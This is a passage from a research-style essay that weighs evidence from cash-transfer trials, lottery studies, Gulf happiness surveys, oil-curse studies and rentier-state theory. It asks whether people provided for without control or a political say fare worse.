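For the workers, the trial is a fairly clean test of a productive role because the job gave them little choice. Hussam and colleagues set the days, checked the sheets and could dock pay for poor work. The job also didn't make the refugees freer to leave the camps or give them more influence over how others ran them. Participants could have organised a similar activity for themselves but had not, which suggests that it helps if someone else wants the work done. Even a government job in the Gulf of doubtful usefulness could therefore be good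 for its holder, provided they believe that somebody needs the work.

It is harder to say how far the result applies to well-off people. Extra money usually matters most to the poor, so if it did little for the refugees' mental health, it would probably do even less for people who already have plenty. But idleness in a camp is much worse than idleness with money, because a rich person without a job can travel, study or run a club, and may not need an employer to feel useful. The trial also involved light, part-time work for a considerate employer, and it lasted only eight weeks.

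When the job ended, the researchers found no sign of the decline that Schulz and Hanusa had seen. Six weeks later, former workers still reported less stress and better physical health than the control group. Six weeks is a much shorter gap than the two years or more in the retirement home, and the workers had known from the start that the job was temporary. Losing control may do less damage when people expect it.

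### The price of deciding for yourself

Two laboratory studies measured how much money people would give up to make a decision themselves. The participants did not depend on anyone else for their living, but unlike the field trials, these studies can separate the wish to decide from the wish for a better result.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, put people in pairs whose interests partly conflicted. One person could either choose between risky projects or let the partner choose. Whoever chose also decided how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The researchers asked the first person to state the minimum effort they would require from the partner before handing over the decision. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to the first person.

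Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. The researchers later asked the same people to value the two gambles when neither involved a decision. If the participants had cared only about money, they would have valued the two equally. On average, they put a value about 17% higher on the gamble they would have faced after handing over the decision, which means they had been passing up better gambles to stay in charge.

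In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also separately estimated each person's chance of getting it right. By their own estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

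People gave up money to keep control, which fits the idea that they value personal choice for more than its results, but the amounts were fairly small. Someone who would give up a tenth of a modest sum to stay in charge might well hand over control for a much larger gain, which is roughly what a generous ruler offers. The decisions took minutes and the stakes were low, though, so it would be a mistake to apply these percentages to a whole life.

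There are other ways to read the results. People may enjoy betting on themselves because they like to be proved right. In the study by Bartling and colleagues, the decision also affected the partner's earnings, so some people may have been paying for power over someone else. People also sometimes pay for things that don't make them happier, and neither study followed the participants to find out whether those who kept control were better off for it.

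None of these experiments tested the effect of giving people a say in collective decisions. The Connecticut residents could complain to the administrator, but she had granted their new responsibilities in a speech and could have withdrawn them. The Rohingya workers had no part in deciding how aid organisations ran the camps, and the laboratory participants made their decisions alone. A trial of collective decision-making would not be especially difficult to design. Researchers could take a large group of care homes, randomly choose some in which residents would elect a council to control part of the budget, and let managers decide how to spend the same amount in the others.

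## Unearned income when people keep control of their lives

Unlike care home residents and refugees in camps, lottery winners and people who receive unconditional cash keep their freedom. They can spend the money as they like, keep working or stop, and vote as they did before. If unearned abundance were harmful in itself, it should harm these people too.

### Swedish lottery winners

Chance decides which lottery players get rich, so big winners should otherwise resemble players who won little or nothing. In 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedes who had played between 1994 and 2011. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $230,000. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, these winners were more satisfied with life than the other players, and the difference had not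 faded after ten years. Most of the winners still had a significant part of the money.

The gain was small, though. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.034 standard deviations per $100,000 won, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 51st percentile. The winners were much more satisfied with their finances but no more satisfied with their health or relationships. Their mental health did not improve, and they were only slightly happier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

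Many winners cut their working hours, and the researchers think this may be one reason they became more satisfied. Like Americans who retire voluntarily, they could choose how much work to give up.

### The Cherokee casino dividend

Unlike a lottery, a dividend can reach a whole community. According to Duke Health, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino on its land in North Carolina in 1996, and tribal leaders decided to share the profits. Every member received a payment twice a year, whether or not they worked, for an average total of at least $5,000 a year. The children's money went into a trust fund until they finished high school.

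Researchers had already spent several years assessing the mental health of 1,420 local children, a quarter of whom were American Indian. *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (Costello, Compton and colleagues, 2003) compared the four years before the casino opened with the four years after. Before it opened, children whose families later escaped poverty had an average of 4.28 psychiatric symptoms, while children who had never been poor had 2.75. After it opened, symptoms among the children who left poverty fell to the level of the never-poor children. Children whose families stayed poor did not improve.

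Behavioural problems, such as defiance and breaking rules, became less common, but anxiety and depression did not change. Non-Indian children whose families left poverty in the same years without a dividend improved in much the same way. Their parents had presumably earned the extra money, so it seems to have made little difference to the children whether the income was earned.

The results at ages 25 and 30 look better still. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) reports that adults whose families had received the dividend averaged 0.58 symptoms of anxiety, compared with 1.94 among other participants, and had about half as many symptoms of depression. They were also in better physical health and took fewer risks, but had about as many alcohol problems as the others.

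The adult figures are harder to interpret because they compare nearly all the American Indian participants with nearly everyone else. Copeland and colleagues adjusted for differences in childhood, and found that symptoms were rarer when families had received the money for longer or had more parents who qualified for it. But those calculations count the non-Indian participants as receiving nothing, so they partly repeat the original comparison. The tribe also invested in local health care, education and housing, which could account for some of the benefit.

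The Cherokee case combines unearned income with a collective say because the tribe governs the casino. People can still disagree about handing out cash. In *Impacts of casinos on key pathways to health*, a study of Californian gaming tribes, most interviewees welcomed the extra tribal income, but some objected to payments to individuals.

### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest recent American trial, which started in November 2020. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40, to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

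According to the 2025 revision of the paper, recipients became 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The freed time went mostly to leisure, and recipients did not find better jobs or spend noticeably more time on childcare or exercise.

Recipients felt better in the first year, but most of the gain had disappeared by the second. By the end, they scored slightly below the control group, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress, and no improvement in physical health on blood tests or other measures.

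Vivalt and colleagues think people got used to the money. Elizabeth Rhodes, who helped lead the trial, suggested in Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024) that short-term cash can't undo the effects of years of poverty. The pandemic may also have contributed, since extra cash could have relieved unusual worries in the first year. Recipients spent nearly all the money, so they were little more secure by the third year than at the start.

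A companion study, summarised by Miller in *New Research*, also found that free money had no effect on political participation or support for democracy. Some recipients came to see work as more important.

### Why a German trial found lasting gains

A German trial paid a similar amount for the same length of time, with much better results. Bohmann and colleagues randomly chose 107 people to receive €1,200 a month from 2021 to 2024 and compared them with 1,580 who did not. Everyone was aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had a below-average income. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%.

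| | American trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| People who received the large payment | 1,000 | 107 |
| Average household at the start | 3 people | 1 person |
| In work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Effect on employment | Small fall | Close to zero |
| Effect on wellbeing | Gone by the second year | Still present 18 months after payments ended |

During the German programme, life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations relative to the control group, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Recipients also felt more autonomous, saw more of their friends and saved over a third of the money. As they got used to the income, the gain in satisfaction with their finances halved over the three years and then mostly disappeared. But about nine tenths of the overall improvement in wellbeing remained after the payments ended.

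Bohmann and colleagues argue that the main difference was control. A German recipient could decide alone how to use €1,200, while an American often had to stretch $1,000 across a family. That would fit the theory that personal choice matters more than money. But the American participants were also poorer and had a weaker safety net, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of control. A better test would compare participants in the American trial who lived alone with those in larger households.

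Another proposed explanation, that Americans lost some of the benefit by working less, can account for very little of the gap. About 39 in every 1,000 recipients left the labour market because of the payments. Even if each had lost a full standard deviation of wellbeing, the average would have fallen by only 0.04 standard deviations.

The German result also calls for caution. The lottery study implies that €43,200, the total each person received, should raise long-run life satisfaction by less than 0.02 standard deviations. The German effect was more than ten times that, even after the payments had stopped. Monthly payments may be better than a lump sum because people can build them into their routines. But all the wellbeing measures were self-reports, and participants knew whether they had been selected for the payments. More than half of the gain in purpose came from a decline in the control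 group. Bohmann and colleagues consider disappointment in that group an unlikely explanation, but with only 107 recipients, another trial of the same design would be valuable.

Newer American trials have had mixed results. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found that $333 a month for four years did not improve the mental or physical health of poor mothers. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) found that Black women in Georgia who received a guaranteed income still reported less distress and better sleep after two years.

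The fall in employment also looks less typical when more trials are considered. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised trials with published employment results. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the trials paid 500 or more people, so most could easily have missed a small fall.

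### Retiring from unemployment

Most people in the cash trials who had jobs kept them, so the trials provide little evidence about being provided for without working. Long-term unemployed people in Germany are closer to that situation, and they are much less satisfied than people with jobs. The cause might be idleness itself, or being idle at an age when others expect them to work. The German study of unemployed people who reached pension age can help separate these explanations, because they stayed just as idle but were no longer expected to work.

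In *Changing Identity* (2011, final version 2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10 in the year they retired, then stayed about the same. People who retired from jobs scored 7.2 before and after. For comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points, according to VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*.

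The researchers explain the rise in terms of identity. People of working age feel that they ought to have a job, and the unemployed fall short of this standard. Once they count as retired, the standard no longer applies. Earlier research that they cite supports this explanation, finding that unemployment in Britain hurts people less in regions where more of their neighbours are unemployed.

Retirement could help for other reasons. It ends the search for work, and a pension may feel more secure than unemployment benefit. Average income also rose by about 6%. Hetschko and colleagues didn't measure people's daily routines and assumed they stayed the same, but their main estimates do adjust for income, health and job search. A typical man who had not been looking for work still gained about 0.3 points, compared with nearly 0.7 for one who had, so relief from job-hunting probably explains only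 part of the rise.

Women who had not been unemployed earlier in life gained almost nothing. The researchers think this supports their explanation, assuming the expectation to have a job affects men more. The result also means the average gain hides large differences between people.

If much of the harm of unemployment comes from the stigma of idleness, then unemployment is a poor guide to a society in which hardly anyone needs a job. Without an expectation to work, people might do about as well as retirees. But removing the stigma would not by itself make people useful, and the Rohingya trial suggests that feeling needed has a value of its own. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, argues that cash gives people autonomy and safety but does not by itself supply meaning, status or a structure for the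 day. In an Austrian town that guaranteed jobs to the long-term unemployed, nearly everyone who received an offer took it. They reported more social contact, more recognition and a fuller day.

### How far the results reach

Money that people can use as they like seems mostly harmless and sometimes helpful. The American trial found no lasting benefit, but no clear harm to wellbeing either. So if a prosperous population without a say is doing badly, abundance alone is unlikely to be the reason. It makes more sense to look at what came with the abundance, such as the loss of a useful role or of control over daily life.

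This inference is weaker for very large sums. A few thousand dollars a year can lift a family out of poverty, but it can't replace the work of a whole society. Recipients in the trials also knew that the payments would stop after a few years, so they had good reason to stay employable. Alaska pays a permanent dividend to all its residents without much effect on employment, but the payment was only about $1,600 in 2019.

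Nearly all the recipients also lived among people who worked, which could bias the results in either direction. A lottery winner who stops working may feel out of place, and would not if everyone else had stopped too. But she also benefits from teachers, friendships and local clubs that might not last if nobody needed to work.

None of these people had to please whoever paid them. The Swedish winners owned their prizes outright, and people in the American trial who refused to answer its surveys still received their payments. All of them could go to court, and Swedish, German and American citizens could vote out their governments. An allowance that a ruler can cut off at will might feel very different, even if it were much larger.

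## Surveys of life satisfaction in oil states and democracies

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have something close to material abundance without agency, since they receive state jobs, subsidies and free services from rulers they cannot vote out. On the whole, they do not report being miserable when pollsters ask about their lives, which suggests that depending on a ruler's goodwill does not make people miserable.

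The current ranking by Helliwell and colleagues uses interviews from 2023 to 2025. The United Arab Emirates came 21st of 147 countries and Saudi Arabia 22nd, just above the United States and well above France and Japan. The last column of the table gives the range of ranks each country could plausibly hold, given sampling error.

| | Rank | Life evaluation (0–10) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
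| Norway | 6 | 7.24 | 5–8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 21 | 6.82 | 12–31 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 6.82 | 12–31 |
| United States | 23 | 6.82 | 12–30 |
| France | 35 | 6.59 | 25–45 |
| Kuwait | 40 | 6.54 | 27–50 |
| Bahrain | 55 | 6.25 | 43–66 |
| Oman | 58 | 6.20 | 43–76 |
| Japan | 61 | 6.13 | 49–72 |

Only 0.005 points separate the Emirates from the United States, so the order of those two and Saudi Arabia is not meaningful. The United States has also become easier to match, having fallen from 17th place in 2013. Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change* attributes the fall largely to lower scores among young adults.

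All 20 countries above the Emirates hold competitive elections, but so do Greece (85th) and India (116th), and most of the top 20 are also rich. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show that having a say in government makes people more satisfied. The Gulf states are also not typical of oil-producing autocracies. Kazakhstan ranks 33rd, but Libya is 81st, Algeria 83rd, Iran 97th and Azerbaijan 102nd.

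The Emirates' fourth place for freedom to make life choices needs more caution. Gulf Today's *UAE first in Arab world and 21st globally in World Happiness Index* (2026) repeats the figure, but Helliwell and colleagues leave the freedom rankings to an online appendix. A year earlier, Gulf Today's *UAE ranks 1st in Arab world and 21st worldwide* (2025) put the country 23rd. Each ranking averages three years of interviews, and the two rankings have two of those years in common. Countries near the top probably score very similarly on a yes-or-no question, in which case a small change in the answers could move one of them 19 places. It is safer to say that people in the Emirates are unusually satisfied with their freedom than that the country ranks fourth.

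### Citizens and foreigners

Most people in the Emirates are foreigners, so the national average mainly reflects their answers. The 2016 happiness report separated the two groups. Nagraj (2017) reports in *Seeking joy* that Emirati citizens averaged 7.06, which would have ranked 15th in the world, while non-Emiratis averaged 6.48, which would have ranked 31st. The overall score was 6.57, which implies that citizens' answers made up only about 16% of the average.

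The UAE ranked 20th in 2018, but its citizens alone would have ranked 11th, according to the UAE Government's *World Happiness Report-2024* page. If the gap in scores between citizens and other residents, and each group's share of the population, are the same as in 2016, a rough estimate is that Emirati citizens would now score about 7.3, close to Swedes and Norwegians. The national ranking probably understates how satisfied citizens are, and they are the main recipients of state benefits.

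In the 2016 report, citizens of the Emirates scored 0.58 points above foreigners living there. In the 20 happiest countries in the 2018 report, people born in the country scored only about 0.2 points above those born abroad. Neither citizens nor foreigners have a meaningful vote in the Emirates, so voting rights can't explain the larger gap there. Generous provision for citizens is a likely reason, although citizens also have their families nearby and can't lose the right to stay by losing a job.

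The foreigners' score is surprisingly high for people who lack both a vote and most of the benefits. But most of them chose to come, and many may judge their lives against what they could earn at home. Dissatisfied foreigners can also leave, and then they drop out of the survey.

Older surveys cover only Gulf nationals. Crabtree's *High Life Ratings Set GCC States Apart in Arab World* reports interviews from 2009 and 2010 in five of the six Gulf monarchies. Gallup counted people as "thriving" if they rated their present life 7 or higher on the ladder and expected to be at 8 or higher in five years. In the median Gulf state, 44% of nationals were thriving, compared with 43% of residents in the median high-income country.

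Life evaluations vary widely among the Gulf states. Gallup's *Life Evaluations in the GCC* puts the share of nationals who were thriving in 2010 at 63% in the Emirates, 56% in Qatar, 44% in Kuwait, 43% in Saudi Arabia and 27% in Bahrain. One in ten Bahrainis counted as "suffering", meaning they gave low scores to both their present and future lives, compared with 1% or 2% of nationals in the Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait.

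These differences follow money more closely than political rights. About half of Emiratis and Qataris told Gallup that they lived comfortably on their income, but only 19% of Bahrainis did. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf at the time, but its citizens were less likely to be thriving than Emiratis or Qataris, who had almost no say in government. With only five countries, though, other differences between them could easily hide a modest benefit from Kuwait's parliament.

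Citizens who have plenty of money still care how the state distributes it. In *What Money Can't Buy*, the political scientists Jocelyn Sage Mitchell and Justin Gengler studied surveys of Qatari citizens, who are among the richest people in the world, and found that those who thought the state distributed its wealth unfairly were less satisfied with their economic situation. This fits the idea that people care about procedures as well as outcomes, but a ruler could address the complaint by sharing the money more fairly, without holding an election.

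### Oil and happiness over time

Two panel studies that followed many countries over several years found conflicting results on whether oil makes people less happy. One covers countries with and without oil from 2000 to 2012. It compares the change in each country's average life evaluation over successive three-year periods with the country's oil rents (the value of the oil it produces minus the cost of producing it).

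Countries that depended more on oil had smaller gains in happiness. In the main models, each additional 10 percentage points of GDP from oil rents was associated with a gain 0.06 to 0.10 points smaller per period. In another model, oil appeared to do harm only above about 13% of GDP. The link was stronger in poorer countries and did not appear for other minerals or farming.

The harm seems to come from having little besides oil. The link disappeared when oil rents were measured per person instead of as a share of the economy. This matters for the Gulf because a ruler's ability to provide for people depends on oil money per person.

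A lack of democracy doesn't seem to be the main reason for the harm either, because the link remained when the researchers took democracy into account. But they estimated democracy's effect indirectly, from a country's distance from the equator and its ethnic diversity. Both could affect happiness in other ways, so this is weak evidence that democracy doesn't matter.

The researchers also calculate that the most oil-dependent country would lose about 1.5 points relative to the least dependent over twelve years, which is more than the present gap between Norway and Japan. This estimate is probably too high because they multiply the loss in one period by four. In their model, unhappier countries also gain faster, which would undo some of the loss. Their separate comparison of happiness levels implies a gap of less than 0.5 points between the most and least oil-dependent countries.

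The study takes its happiness figures from the Gallup World Poll, but Gallup launched the poll only in 2005, so it is unclear where the figures for the first few years of the study period came from.

The other panel study covers 31 net oil exporters from 2006 to 2019. It found no sign that higher oil rents lowered life evaluations. If anything, happiness rose more with income where oil rents were higher.

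The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The study of exporters compares happiness among countries that all have oil but earn different levels of rent from it, so it can't show whether they would be happier with no oil at all. It also leaves out Norway, Oman, Algeria and Iraq for lack of data. But the choice of countries can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the analysis with a worldwide sample gave much the same result.

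Method probably matters more. The study that found harm relies heavily on differences between countries, and most of its results lose statistical significance when the analysis covers only changes within each country. The study's explanation is that oil dependence changes too slowly to leave much within-country change to measure. That is a fair defence, but the harm could still come from something else that oil-dependent countries have in common, such as a history of conflict.

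The apparent harm also varied with the years studied, and was about twice as large in the periods around the 2008 financial crisis as in earlier ones. A study that covers a bad period for oil economies is more likely to find a resource curse, and the instability of oil income may be what hurts people.

Neither study measured how much governments provided for their people. Oil rents show how much money a country gets from its oil, but the government may spend that money on housing and hospitals or let officials steal it. The evidence for an oil curse is weak, and even strong evidence would not show that people suffer from being provided for.

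### Feeling free and having a say

People who feel free to choose what they do with their lives tend to rate those lives more highly. In the main model of Helliwell and colleagues, a country scores about 0.15 points higher on the ladder if 10 percentage points more of its people are satisfied with their freedom. National income per person that is about two thirds higher is associated with the same difference.

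Cheerful people might say yes to the freedom question and also give their lives a high score, which would create a link even if freedom had no effect. To check for this, Helliwell and colleagues randomly split each country's respondents in half and used one half's answers to the freedom question and three other social questions to predict the other half's life evaluations. The links became less than 6% weaker, so individual cheerfulness explains very little of them. The test can't rule out that whole cultures differ in how positively they answer surveys.

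Inglehart, Foa and colleagues (2008) found in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data to track change. They argue that economic growth, democratisation and greater social tolerance gave people a stronger sense of free choice, which made them happier.

On this account, democracy helps largely by giving people more control over their own lives. The finding therefore supports collective say less than it first appears to, because a monarchy that offers personal choice without elections might provide much of the same benefit. The United Arab Emirates may be an example. Its residents are among the most satisfied with their freedom, but Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 18 points out of 100 on its *United Arab Emirates* page and classes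 it as "not free". The score also counts some personal freedoms, such as being able to change job or move house, so it is not a pure measure of collective say, but it is much closer to one than the survey question is.

Even feeling free may matter less in the Emirates than elsewhere. In a study of more than 17,000 citizens and foreign residents whom Gallup interviewed there between 2006 and 2017, satisfaction with their freedom had no significant link with life satisfaction. One possible reason is that nearly everyone was satisfied with their freedom, leaving too few dissatisfied people for a clear comparison. Another is that people there judge their lives mainly by other things. Crabtree reports that Gulf nationals were most likely to call faith and family essential.

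Unemployment had no significant link with satisfaction in that study either, though in most rich countries it lowers satisfaction a great deal. Foreigners generally need a job to stay in the Emirates, so many of the unemployed were probably citizens with support from their families and the state. The result fits the German evidence that being out of work hurts less when nobody expects you to work. The sample may also have had too few unemployed people to show a link.

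### The Swiss cantons

Switzerland offers a better test of whether having a say in politics makes people happier. Its 26 cantons share a national government and have fairly similar living standards, but citizens in some cantons can force a public vote on laws and spending much more easily than in others. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) scored the cantons on these rights and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of about 6,000 residents. People were more satisfied in cantons where these rights were stronger.

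Foreigners in Switzerland gained less life satisfaction than Swiss citizens did from living in a canton with strong voting rights. They live under the same cantonal policies as their Swiss neighbours but mostly cannot vote on them. Frey and Stutzer took this as evidence that citizens benefit from being able to take part, as well as from any better policies that result.

The reported link between voting rights and life satisfaction in Swiss cantons has not held up well. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Dorn, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) used newer and more detailed data and found no robust link. Language is a large part of the problem, because German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger voting rights than French- and Italian-speaking ones. A cultural difference in satisfaction, or in how people report it, can therefore look like an effect of democracy.

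Culture might also explain the result for foreigners. If something about German-speaking Swiss culture makes people more satisfied, foreigners who did not grow up in it would presumably benefit less, whether or not they could vote.

The failure to confirm the result weakens the claim that democratic procedures raise wellbeing in themselves. It has less bearing on people with no say at all, because every Swiss citizen can help elect a cantonal and a national government. The studies therefore compare people who have a large say with people who have a larger one. Extra votes could add little to wellbeing even if losing the vote altogether would greatly reduce it.

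### How far to trust the answers

Gulf surveys are most likely to miss migrant labourers. Before 2013, Gallup interviewed people in the Gulf only in Arabic, according to Nagraj. It then added English to reach more foreigners, but a labourer who spoke neither language well would still have been hard to interview. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026) excludes dormitories and other group housing from face-to-face surveys. Gallup now surveys the Gulf by telephone, and the codebook does not make clear whether the exclusion also applies to telephone surveys.

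Who is interviewed can greatly affect a country's rank. Rizvi, in *UAE ranked 28th happiest country in the world*, notes that the Emirates ranked 14th in 2013. The 2016 happiness report attributed the fall to changes in the survey, especially the inclusion of more foreigners, rather than to events in the country. If the surveys miss labourers, the rankings could overstate foreigners' satisfaction, but this would have little effect on the figures for citizens.

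Governments can also influence which questions pollsters ask. Gallup requires its local contractors to get any necessary government approvals before interviewing, and The National's *Gallup poll to examine region* reports that Gallup leaves out some questions in some countries for fear of causing offence. Where there are no answers about corruption in government, Helliwell and colleagues use answers about corruption in business instead. So researchers may know how satisfied people in an autocracy are with their lives but not what they think of their rulers.

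People may also be afraid to answer honestly. A question about your own life is less dangerous than one about the government, but a cautious person might still prefer to sound content. Suppose a fifth of respondents in the Emirates added two points to their true score. The average would be 0.4 points too high, and correcting it would move the country from 21st to about 46th, next to Estonia. The exact rank is therefore sensitive to this kind of error, but even after this fairly large correction, people in the Emirates would be more satisfied than people in Japan.

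The Bahraini results suggest that fear does not always silence people. In 2010, Gallup interviewed Bahrainis face to face, and 87% of those it approached took part, the highest response rate among the five Gulf states it surveyed. Many respondents said their lives were going badly, months before mass protests began in February 2011. But Emiratis may be more cautious, and in Kuwait only half of the people Gallup approached agreed to an interview.

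Official enthusiasm for happiness could also affect the answers. The Emirati government appointed a minister of happiness in 2016 and aimed to make the country one of the world's happiest by the end of the decade, so some citizens may feel that giving a high score is patriotic. But some of the reported satisfaction may be a real result of the policy, since a government that tries to find out how people feel and then acts on it is doing roughly what defenders of guardianship recommend.

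General questions can also miss specific problems. In the 2010 surveys, between 86% and 96% of Gulf nationals said they were satisfied with their health, yet Gallup found higher rates of pain, depression and health problems than one would expect from those answers. If people rate their lives as generously as their health, the ladder may miss difficulties that more detailed questions would reveal.

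Adaptive preferences are harder to detect, because people whose wants have shrunk to fit their situation would be truthful in saying they are satisfied. The freedom question is especially vulnerable to this problem, because someone who no longer wants to criticise the government can honestly answer yes.

Comparing generations gives a partial check, since only older people in the Gulf can remember life before the oil boom. In most of the world, young people are more likely than old people to be thriving, but in the Gulf in 2010 there was no difference. Older Gulf nationals were therefore unusually satisfied by international standards, as you would expect if they were comparing the present with a poorer past. But young nationals, who had known only abundance, were just as likely to be thriving.

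In the 2010 surveys, nationals were about equally likely to be thriving at every level of education. In the larger Emirati study, men with a university education were more satisfied than other men, while for women it made no difference. Educated people should have been less content if people were content only because they did not know what they were missing, or if schooling made them demand control, as Mill expected. Some of these people may well have wanted a say in government, but not having one did not noticeably lower how they rated their lives.

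## Oil and phosphate states compared

The Gulf monarchs share much of their oil money with their citizens, which is probably one reason those citizens rate their lives highly. But some autocrats with just as much oil per person leave their people poor. Comparing these states can help explain why rulers provide for people whose taxes they don't need, and how secure that support is.

### How rent replaces tax

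A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource, such as oil, rather than from taxing its people's work. Hertog (2010), in *The sociology of the Gulf rentier systems*, traces theories of such states to Hossein Mahdavy in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani gave the best-known version in 1987.

The argument is that a government that lives on taxes needs people to work, declare their earnings and pay, so they can demand something in return, such as a say in how it spends the money. A government that sells oil abroad doesn't need their taxes, so they have much less to bargain with. It can also use some of the oil money to give them free services and state jobs. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, describe the result as a "rentier bargain", in which citizens receive financial support and give up their claim to oversee the government. The term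 overstates citizens' role, since the ruler can change the terms without consulting anyone.

Gengler and colleagues cite several studies that contradict the idea that citizens mainly want money and will stay out of politics if they are prosperous. One researcher interviewed more than 100 Gulf citizens who had joined the opposition despite having financial reasons not to. A national survey in Bahrain found that people's political views depended mainly on their religious community, and much less on their own finances. The interviews can't show how common such people are, but they do show that some citizens want a say even when the state provides for them.

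Rulers also have cheaper ways to win support. Gengler (2016), in *The Political Economy of Sectarianism in the Gulf*, analysed surveys from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar and found that citizens who cared most about security were willing to accept worse economic performance in return for stability. This gives rulers a reason to exaggerate threats, and they may provide less for a frightened population than for a calm one.

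The theory also doesn't explain why a ruler would share the money. If he doesn't need people's taxes, he has little economic reason to keep them healthy or educated, and educated people may be better at organising against him. Some formal models therefore predict that oil-rich rulers will neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, try to explain why some do and others don't.

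Most cross-country studies find that oil is associated with worse health and schooling. But Eibl and Hertog point out that these studies usually compare oil states with other countries at the same national income. A poor country that strikes oil can quickly reach the income of an industrial one without having had generations to build schools and hospitals, so it looks bad in such a comparison even if oil has improved people's lives. The few studies that avoid this problem find that oil helps on average, though its effects may differ greatly between countries.

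### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor around 1970, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Eibl and Hertog use them to show how differently rulers with similar resources can treat their people.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
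| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

Child mortality fell by 94% in Oman, where Sultan Qaboos built public services quickly. It fell by 59% in Equatorial Guinea, where President Obiang's small circle kept control of the oil money and most people stayed in severe poverty. (Eibl and Hertog call the Equatorial Guinea figures infant mortality, but they are so high that they probably cover all children under five.)

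The table makes the comparison look more even than it is, because Oman found oil in the 1960s while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s, as Thompson (2017) notes in *Equatorial Guinea*. For about half the period, Obiang had little oil money to share. But the late start can't explain everything. Equatorial Guinea had become the richest country in Africa per person and 43rd in the world, yet ranked only 144th on the UN's 2014 human development index, which combines income with health and education. Oman, by contrast, made visible progress within a few years of the decision to spend.

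Eibl and Hertog think that oil-rich rulers become generous when they face a mass movement that wants to take over the central government. Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of losing power if he keeps all the oil money, and a 5% chance if he spends a fifth of it on welfare. On average he would keep 76% of the money by sharing (0.95 × 0.8) and 70% by not sharing. If his risk were only 2% to begin with, he would do better to keep everything. A ruler without oil might face the same threat but be unable to pay for both soldiers and schools. Welfare is also less useful against separatists, who want a state of their own more than they want better services from the existing one.

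Oman's history fits this account well. Sultan Said had oil revenue from the mid-1960s but spent very little of it on his people. He allotted 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". A rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 and turned into a Marxist campaign to take over the whole country. A second group launched attacks in the north in 1970, and that July Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

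The new sultan, Qaboos, ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Pupil numbers rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and schools increased from 3 to 68 by 1973. According to British records, Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution. He also kept spending heavily on the army, which defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

To see whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that faced serious threats with a weighted mix of unthreatened countries whose health and schooling had previously followed a similar path. In oil-rich states facing a movement seeking to take over the government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in the comparison group. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Oil states facing separatists showed no consistent improvement,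 and neither did countries without oil.

The evidence is limited. The result holds for left-wing movements but not for the smaller number of religious and far-right ones, and threats don't arise at random. British advisers had an unusually strong influence in Oman. Repression also increased after these threats, so people who got more schools often got more policing.

If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got their schools and clinics partly because some of them could threaten the government. That is a violent form of collective say, but it suggests that people who could never threaten their ruler might get much less. But Oman kept providing generously long after the rebels had gone. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare is hard to withdraw once people have it, because cutting it gives opponents a cause. If so, one successful threat may be enough to keep welfare in place after the threat has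 passed.

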